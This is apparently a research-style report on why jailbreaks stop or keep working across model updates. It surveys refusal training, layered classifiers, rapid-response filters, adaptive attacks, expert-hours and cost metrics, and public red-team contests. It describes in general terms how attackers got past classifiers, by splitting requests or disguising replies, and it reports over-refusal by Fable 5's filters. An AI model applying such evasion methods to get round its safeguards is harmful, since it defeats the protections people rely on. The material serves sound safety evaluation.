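Liu and colleagues' figures cover ten upgrades between models with refusal training: seven within the GPT families, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and two from Llama 2 to Llama 3. In three of the ten, the newer model refused less often under at least two of the three automated methods. Including Fable 5.1 brings the count to four out of eleven. Researchers did not choose these upgrades at random, most of them date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the differences are small, so the true rate could easily be higher or lower than one in three. But it is clearly too high for a tester to assume that a new version will resist attacks at least as well as the one it replaced.

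## Why do particular techniques stop working after an update?

An old jailbreak can fail on a new version because the developer changed the model's training, the filters around it or the policy on what it may answer, or because the provider restricted the tester's account. The cause affects which attacks are likely to work next. Suppose a cooking assistant is meant to keep the house sauce recipe secret. If an update only trained it to recognise one famous prompt, a customer could reword that prompt and still get the recipe, but rewording should fail if the update trained it to recognise any attempt to get the recipe.

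### Changes inside the model

The simplest cause is training on known attacks. The developer collects prompts that have worked, pairs each with a refusal and adds the pairs to the training data. In the grammar experiment by Klerings and colleagues, more varied refusal examples removed most of the weakness to unusual phrasing, which is the best evidence that the range of examples matters. Companies don't publish their training data, so the evidence for commercial models is indirect, such as the GPT-3.5 snapshot that refused to calculate "1 + 1" inside an old jailbreak prompt.

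A developer can also train the model to reason about its rules before it answers. OpenAI introduced this method, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The model first learns from example replies that include written reasoning about the relevant safety rules. A second model, which has the rules in its prompt, then scores new replies, and training rewards those that comply. This should help against disguised requests. If a customer asked for a story about an apprentice making the house sauce, the assistant could work out that the story would contain the recipe and that the chain's rule therefore applies.

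Results so far are mixed on whether reasoning makes models harder to attack. Xu and colleagues found that persuasion and multilingual prompts worked far less often on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI had changed much else between the two. In the 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the Llama model trained on written reasoning failed about twice as often as the one trained on preferences between replies. That experiment compared training methods, so it doesn't show the effect of reasoning while the model answers. To measure that, a tester can send the same prompts to one snapshot with reasoning on and then off. The weights stay the same, so if the filters do too, a lower attack success rate with reasoning on would come from the reasoning.

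A more capable model may also recognise a disguised request that its refusal training never covered. Some evidence comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filter classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data. At a fixed rate of false alarms, larger classifiers generally caught more attacks, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But a chat model also has to answer requests, so understanding more disguised requests can make it more vulnerable. GPT-4, for example, understood and answered encoded requests.

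### Changes around the model

A new filter can stop a technique without any change to the model. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its refusal training is often months behind the latest attacks. Developers can retrain a separate classifier much more often. If a technique stops working on a snapshot whose weights haven't changed, the cause must lie elsewhere, and a new filter is a likely one.

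A change of policy can look like a change in resistance. When it launched in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company later rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced biology-related handovers by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers many questions about symptoms and lab results, but still hands over requests about virology and toxicology. A tester who had counted questions about lab results as harmful would have recorded this policy change as a sharp fall in resistance.

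Policy can also become stricter. Anthropic has published a list of cybersecurity tasks, sorted from prohibited to benign, that shows what Fable 5's filters should block, and warns that the classifiers may change. To detect a policy change, a tester can send both versions the same requests without a jailbreak. If the new cooking assistant refuses to discuss tomato sauce at all, an old jailbreak that asked for a tomato sauce recipe may have failed for that reason alone.

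Account restrictions affect a user rather than a prompt. In a 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected that the most worrying users would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore combined filters that act during a conversation with more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Later detection can interrupt a long project but may come too late to stop a short one, as it did in GAO's tests. If prompts of every kind start failing on one account while the same prompts still work for other testers, the cause may be a restriction.

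### Filters trained on written rules

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained using a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For the cooking assistant, the constitution might forbid the quantities in the house sauce but permit its allergens and anything about other sauces. A model without safety training writes example requests and replies of both kinds. Software then translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them, so the training data includes each kind of content in many forms.

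Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to check the user's input and another to score the reply after every token and stop it once the score passed a threshold. They invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports they submitted showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which made it impractical.

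For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the thresholds. In tests using automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The researchers had kept some of the attack techniques out of the training data, so the classifiers had learned more than a list of known attacks. But the researchers had prepared the attacks in advance, and participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

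*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of these classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to disguise its reply. For example, if a customer had a cooking assistant call each ingredient by the name of a flower, a filter that checked only the reply might mistake the recipe for gardening advice.

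To counter both, Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request that led to it. This classifier took more compute to run, so they added a lighter one that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the main one. In the final system, the first check is a simple probe of the model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

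The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness here means that an attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for this comparison | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
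| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computing power, but its gains on the other two measures are less certain. Anthropic compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, a drop of 87%. But the rebuilt first generation already refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that drop.

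One serious weakness is also too few to give a reliable rate. If the final system had been as weak as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty rules and questions changed between tests too. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

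### Retraining a filter after a new attack

A developer can watch for new attacks and respond quickly instead of trying to stop every attack in advance. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with six jailbreak techniques, assuming that the developer had seen only one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers used them to update a filter on the user's input.

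The most effective method was to retrain the filter, a small language model, on the imitations. This cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new prompts that used the same techniques, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants of the techniques, such as a different cipher. Retraining without the imitations left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

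Peng and colleagues also had a model write text patterns for detecting and blocking the attacks, using one example of each technique. The patterns cut the success rate of those techniques more than 15-fold, but were much less effective than the retrained filter against variants. After retraining, the filter refused only slightly more harmless messages. The test may understate that increase a little, because the harmless messages used in training and testing came from the same collection.

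Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the report led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June 2026. By the time access resumed on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies only to the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different one.

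Filters also become less effective if nobody updates them. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month.

Weekly retraining kept the detection rate at 99.7%, even though no person labelled the new prompts. Each week the existing detector classified the latest prompts, and the researchers trained its successor on those labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each detector to detect most of the new ones. Retraining worked less well when people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month.

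The dataset may understate how quickly attacks change. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 originals on a sharing website, and Piet and colleagues estimated from users' votes how often each would have appeared. They also left out conversations with several messages and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

Against two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies. A different kind of monitor caught 51% and 79%. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserts ten others in turn and checks whether a small model answers them. It therefore detects a jailbreak by its effect, whatever the wording. The monitor can run only after a prompt has produced a harmful reply, so it is better for finding new attacks than for blocking them.

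### Blocking a prompt, a technique or an aim

A safeguard can detect a particular prompt, a general technique or the harmful aim behind a request. Detecting any of these blocks the original jailbreak, but which other prompts the safeguard blocks depends on which one it detects.

| What the safeguard recognises | Paraphrase of the old jailbreak | Harmless question inside the old jailbreak | New technique, same harmful aim |
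|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Works | Refused | Works |
| The technique | Fails | Refused | Works |
| The harmful aim | Fails | Answered | Fails |

Real safeguards fall between these cases. The text patterns that Peng and colleagues tested were closer to blocking prompts, and their retrained filter was closer to blocking techniques. The detector from Piet and colleagues also seems to have learned techniques, since it caught old ones almost perfectly and missed most of the new ones. Constitutional Classifiers come closer to recognising an aim, because they stopped most attacks of kinds they weren't trained on. But the first generation missed the same aim when attackers disguised it in the reply.

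### Tests an outsider can run

Anyone who can prompt both versions can test the first of these predictions by putting a harmless question inside the old jailbreak. For the cooking assistant, the question might be how to make mayonnaise. If the new version gives the recipe when asked plainly but refuses when the question is inside the jailbreak, it is reacting to the jailbreak's wording or form. If it answers both times, it may recognise when a request has a harmful aim, or it may have learned from harmless examples of the same technique.

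The next test is to paraphrase the jailbreak. The tester should first check that the paraphrases work on the old version, because the update can't have blocked a paraphrase that already failed. If 40 paraphrases get the sauce recipe from the old version and 30 still get it from the new one, although the original prompt now fails, the update has probably blocked little more than the original wording. If all 40 fail on the new version, the tester can move on to variants of the technique, and then to techniques the developer is unlikely to have seen.

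Comparing a model with and without its filters shows whether the model or the filters made a technique stop working. Sharma and colleagues made this comparison with a random tenth of the prompts from their human attackers.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
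| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Almost all the added resistance came from the classifiers. The first figure is low because attackers often reworded the questions until little harmful content was left, so even an unprotected model rarely gave a harmful answer. The comparison may also undervalue safety training, because people wrote these prompts for a model that already had it.

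Outsiders can run this kind of comparison on an open model by adding a filter. For a commercial model, they need two versions of the service, such as Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both still use the same underlying model in version 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos. Other testers can use the label that Anthropic's developer interface returns when a classifier stops a reply, but they can't find out whether the model would have refused anyway.

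### What stays hidden

Even with these tests, an outsider can't always tell why a technique stopped working. A model that refuses every paraphrase might have been trained on similar attacks, learned to reason about its rules, or become better at reading disguised text, and its replies could look the same in each case. To separate these explanations, a tester would need the training data or a version of the model trained without the change. Developers rarely provide either, partly because such details could help attackers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for that reason.

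Developers may also hide a safeguard altogether. Anthropic did this in Fable 5 with its limits on helping to build competing models, which Willison pointed out. In a review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology. The company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because they "can be probed", while invisible ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms. It called the invisible approach the wrong trade-off and warned that the visible replacement would flag more harmless requests for a while. Fortune (2026) reported a strong backlash, including from safety experts who usually side with the company.

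Outsiders who don't know what a safeguard covers may not be able to agree on whether someone has broken it. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, had posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving information about explosives and other sensitive topics. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the model's core safeguards. The list of cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic published in July makes such disputes easier to settle, but only for cybersecurity.

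### The cost of blocking by resemblance

A safeguard that reacts to wording or subject will also stop some harmless requests, and even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people. Suppose the cooking assistant receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A filter that matched the last-month figures for Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector would stop 945 jailbreaks and about 999 harmless messages, so more than half of the messages it blocked would be harmless.

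Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak may then get the model to answer only requests within that margin. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected independent measurements of the effect in June 2026. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when an older model answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Its score on Vals AI's overall index of useful tasks, however, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over all subjects can therefore hide severe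 over-refusal in one.

These blocks came mainly from the classifiers rather than the trained refusals, since Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its general usage policy. The system card for their successors reported that Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic said Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

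*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the latest version, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. The 55% figure covers all blocked requests, so it alone can't show how many of them were harmless. To check that resistance hasn't fallen, a tester would have to attack both versions and also send them harmless requests.

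### Safe answers instead of flat refusals

Both kinds of error are hard to avoid when a model has to decide from the request alone whether to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes judging the reply instead. During training, an unsafe reply receives a penalty that grows with the severity of the harm. A helpful reply receives a reward, even if it helps only indirectly, such as by suggesting a safe alternative.

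For the cooking assistant, this would mean giving as much help as possible without revealing the recipe. A customer who claimed to be the head chef might get general advice on balancing a tomato sauce. The assistant wouldn't need to verify the claim, because the reply would be safe for an impostor too. The real chef would have to get the quantities some other way.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and compared it with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes, and much more helpful. When it failed, the harm was less severe. Because the two models differed in other ways, OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which produced results in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

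Judging the reply should make false identities and stories less effective, but it offers less protection against a customer who splits the recipe into ten questions. It also makes refusal counts a poor measure of safety, because a reply that gives only general cooking advice isn't a refusal but reveals nothing about the recipe.

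## Can attackers who adapt still break the newest models?

Attackers who search for new prompts can still get past the safeguards of the newest models, but the best-defended ones take far more effort to break than leading models did a couple of years ago. Old prompts are a poor measure of that effort, because developers have usually seen them and may have trained the new version to recognise them. A real attacker needs only one prompt to work, and can read each refusal, change the wording and try again.

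A fixed attack is still informative when it works. The old public jailbreak that FAR.AI tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed a weakness in the new model. But when a fixed attack fails, the tester learns only that those prompts no longer work.

### Old and new prompts on the same snapshots

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. A fixed set of handwritten jailbreaks from the internet worked on 77.2% of the questions for the March snapshot, 66.1% for June and 51.3% for November. Prompts that Takemoto generated anew for each snapshot worked on more than 80% of the questions on all three snapshots.

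The new prompts succeeded more often than the handwritten ones with about the same number of attempts. Takemoto tried 24 handwritten prompts on each question and counted a success if any of them worked, while the search for new prompts had up to 25 attempts. Asking the November snapshot the plain question 25 times got an answer to 34.4% of the questions. The handwritten prompts raised that by only 17 percentage points, and the new ones by 47. PAIR, the older search method, reached 72.8% with the same number of attempts, so the result doesn't depend on one way of searching.

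Some of the questions were mild, such as requests for legal opinions, and the judge was a GPT-3.5 model. But the pattern also appears on more serious questions. The November snapshot answered none of the 30 questions about illegal activity when asked plainly, 10% of them with handwritten prompts, and 60% with new prompts. A tester with only the handwritten prompts would have seen a large improvement over the three snapshots, but most of that improvement disappeared when someone searched for new prompts.

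### Twelve defences tested again

Published defences have often done much worse against attackers who adapt than in their original tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the papers that introduced them. Those papers had mostly used fixed prompts, or general search programs that took no account of how the defence worked. The new team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power. It also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

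Some of these defences had looked very strong against fixed attacks. Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, had cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to about 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, the earlier defence of this kind, failed in every case tested. For two defences that only add to the prompt, attack success rates were as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.

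Filters did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the results. Secrecy helped somewhat, as attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did.

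A search program and a group of people attacked the same selection of cases. The program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. So even an adaptive program can miss weaknesses that people find, but the comparison favours the people because only one of several hundred had to succeed.

These results are strong evidence that a low score on fixed prompts is a poor guide to how a defence will fare against an attacker who adapts. They are weaker evidence about the newest commercial services, because most of the defences came from research papers and the attackers sometimes had information that an ordinary user wouldn't, such as a filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also said that they were testing only whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

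### Hours of expert work

If determined attackers nearly always succeed in the end, the success rate will be close to 100% for every model, so it is more useful to compare models by the effort attackers need. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and still the latest edition, gives the time AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. They found one for every system they tested.

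AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took one expert about 10 minutes to break, and the later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Both attacks worked about equally well.

The 40-fold increase is limited evidence that refusals improved from one version to the next. AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer, so they may not be versions of one product, although the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as "between model generations". The expert also broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. Whoever discovered the public attack may have spent far longer than 10 minutes on it, so part of the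 difference comes from what the expert already knew.

The testers' growing skill has the opposite effect. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders make progress. If the team that spent 7 hours on the later system was more skilled than the one that broke the earlier system, the difference in hours understates how much the safeguards improved. Davies called hours "a pretty rough metric" and said AISI was working on better ones.

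### Why the hours vary so much

According to Davies, AISI needed about 30 minutes to break one developer's latest model and about 5 hours to break another's. The time also varied by subject within a single model, which took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. This may explain why a model can look robust in its developer's safety report while people online quickly post harmful replies from it.

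Davies attributes these differences mainly to how much each company has invested in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and not to how capable its models are. The variation between subjects within one model supports this, since the model is equally capable in each. Something must have made it harder to get answers to biological requests in particular, and dedicated safeguards are the likely explanation. Another possible reason, according to AISI, is that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

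AISI also compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against the idea that models become harder to attack just by becoming more capable. It doesn't directly show that investment explains the differences, because AISI published no figures on what companies spent. The contest also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many hours attackers needed.

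A more capable model can be easier to attack if its filters aren't improved along with it. Suppose the chain upgrades its cooking assistant but keeps the old, smaller classifier that checks messages for the sauce recipe. If the new assistant can converse in a code that the classifier can't decode, a customer can use that code to ask for the recipe without the classifier detecting the request.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

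FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) divides known jailbreaks into 67 components, including role-play, encodings and follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The results, published in July 2026, cover the flagship models of four companies.

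The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the 72 requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests and used all 72 for those that passed again.

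| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Expert-chosen attacks worked far better than random ones on the two weaker models. About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-chosen ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. Both kinds of attack did best on the same models and domains, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses the random attacks had also exposed, but more effectively.

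The counts are probably too low. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the automated judges had missed 24% of the real successes and counted 2% of the failures as successes. But FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a universal jailbreak here means the model gave specific, relevant instructions that might not work.

### How firm are the dollar figures?

The $58 is an average: what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to search until the first success. That estimate is roughly a product:

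cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to check each attack

Suppose each attempt to get the sauce recipe costs 1 cent, one attack in 50 works reliably, and checking an attack takes 20 attempts on average. Finding a reliable attack would cost about $10 (0.01 × 50 × 20). The full calculation also allows for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten separate tricks.

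Cost estimates vary considerably with the method used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattacks, its weakest domain, at $24. For an attacker who stops at the first success, the estimate is $206, and cyberattacks become the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 failed. If that attacker skips the quick check on eight requests and tests every attack in full, the estimate rises to $954. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single cost estimate.

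The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The paper doesn't support this, because an attack could count as universal by working in a single domain, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The figure of more than $14,000 is a fairly weak lower bound. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work. Out of 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks. The expert-chosen attacks also failed, which makes a number that high less likely but doesn't rule it out.

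FAR.AI gives the same bound, about $14,200, wherever its random attacks found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. This bound therefore depends on the size of the test, and we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### A minimum standard, and the attacks it leaves out

Timm and colleagues used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if none of these attacks, or others easily found by combining their components, can reliably make it help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that every developer could meet the standard, because other companies already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. These include monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, and classifiers like those that made Anthropic's models harder to attack.

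The standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks. FAR.AI sent the same prompts to every model and didn't revise them after a refusal. It wrote its own versions of published jailbreaks, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones. This makes the test harder for a model to pass than one that reuses published prompts, but easier than an attack by someone who keeps revising their prompts until one works. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest models.

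Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, also said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. FAR.AI calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health". According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave had until recently been fairly pessimistic about whether effective defences were possible. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a good reason to be less pessimistic, but only about attackers who reuse and combine known techniques.

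### Contests with thousands of attackers

Public contests test models against people who adapt. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services, runs them with cash prizes and hides the models' names from participants. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. The company has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, though it publishes its methods and a policy on independence. That interest matters less when comparing models, since wanting models in general to look weak wouldn't give the company a reason to favour one over another.

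The latest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and included 24 models. The hardest to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. The difference is clearer as a number of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^(number of attempts)

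An attacker would have an even chance of breaking Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 6 attempts and GPT-6.1 Terra within 231. A few hundred messages would probably be enough to break even the most resistant model in the contest.

In practice, attempts are not independent, and attackers differ greatly in skill. One set of results on the tracker covers 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 messages per person. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever broke a model. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages and given up. Still, skilled attackers can evidently succeed more often than the average rate suggests, and most people less often.

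Gray Swan also runs its own benchmarks on each new release and keeps the test prompts private so developers can't train on them. A single attempt against the newest models has a low but nonzero chance of success.

| Model, tested November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The company's tests use attacks from the contests, so a low benchmark score shows resistance to a good collection of unpublished prompts more than resistance to a person who adapts. A single success is also much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, so these percentages don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in an earlier OpenAI model.

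### Changes in the attackers

The effort needed to break a model depends on who is attacking and what tools they have, so it can change while the model stays the same. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attack that used to take hours of an expert's time may take mostly computing time. Dollar estimates can also fall without any change in the safeguards. If a provider halves the price of using its model, the estimated cost of breaking it under FAR.AI's method also halves.

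The difference between an old model's figure and its successor's may therefore reflect the attackers as much as the models. Gray Swan's contests have the same problem, because each one draws different people, who may have learned from the previous one. Results for different models within one contest are easier to interpret than results for one company's models across several contests.

FAR.AI tested some older versions with the same set of attacks, which removes most of this problem. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, while the expert-chosen attacks had found ten for Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3, and the random attacks found more universal jailbreaks for it overall. The upgrade therefore fixed the weakness in biology but did not make the model harder to break in general.

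The test found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's older models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) or in their newer ones (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). The newer models could still be much harder to break than the older ones, or somewhat easier, because the test can't distinguish between models with no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues say that their own and others' recent testing has found both companies' safeguards much more robust than those of earlier models, which they credit to more than a year of work on layered defences. Together with the hours AISI reported, this is reasonable evidence that the best safeguards have improved, at least for the weapons-related requests that those companies have worked hardest to block.

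The difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence about how well a model refuses harmful requests in general. In Franco's tests, which used a much broader set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. A universal jailbreak matters most to someone who needs many answers for a long project. Someone who wants a single harmful answer needs only one prompt that works once, and that prompt could be easy to find even if a universal jailbreak is hard to find.

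## Why can two attack success rates rarely be compared?

An attack success rate depends on the judge, the number of tries per request and how the tester set up the model and the attack, as well as on the model itself. Published rates usually differ in at least one of these test conditions. Suppose one tester got last year's cooking assistant to reveal the house sauce recipe on 20% of requests, and another got this year's to reveal it on 10%. The new version may refuse more reliably, or the second tester may have used a stricter judge or allowed fewer tries per request.

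### The judge can reverse a ranking

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreak techniques on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They judged the replies in three ways. The first used a word list and counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier, trained on people's preferences between replies, to score how risky each reply was. The third used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to rate how useful each reply would be to the attacker, following the scoring instructions of the StrongREJECT benchmark.

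| Technique | Word list | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight techniques | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight techniques when scored with the word list or the classifier, and the lowest when scored with the StrongREJECT instructions. The gap came largely from replies that only translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal phrase nor useful information. This happened in 31 of 50 cases checked on one model.

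A tester can't convert one judge's rates into another's by assuming that one is always stricter. For the fictional scenario, the classifier counted no successes, while the StrongREJECT instructions gave 56 out of 150. Judges vary just as much between papers. Huang and colleagues list seven jailbreak studies whose tests for success range from the absence of refusal phrases to a breach of a company's usage policy.

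### Scoring how useful a reply is

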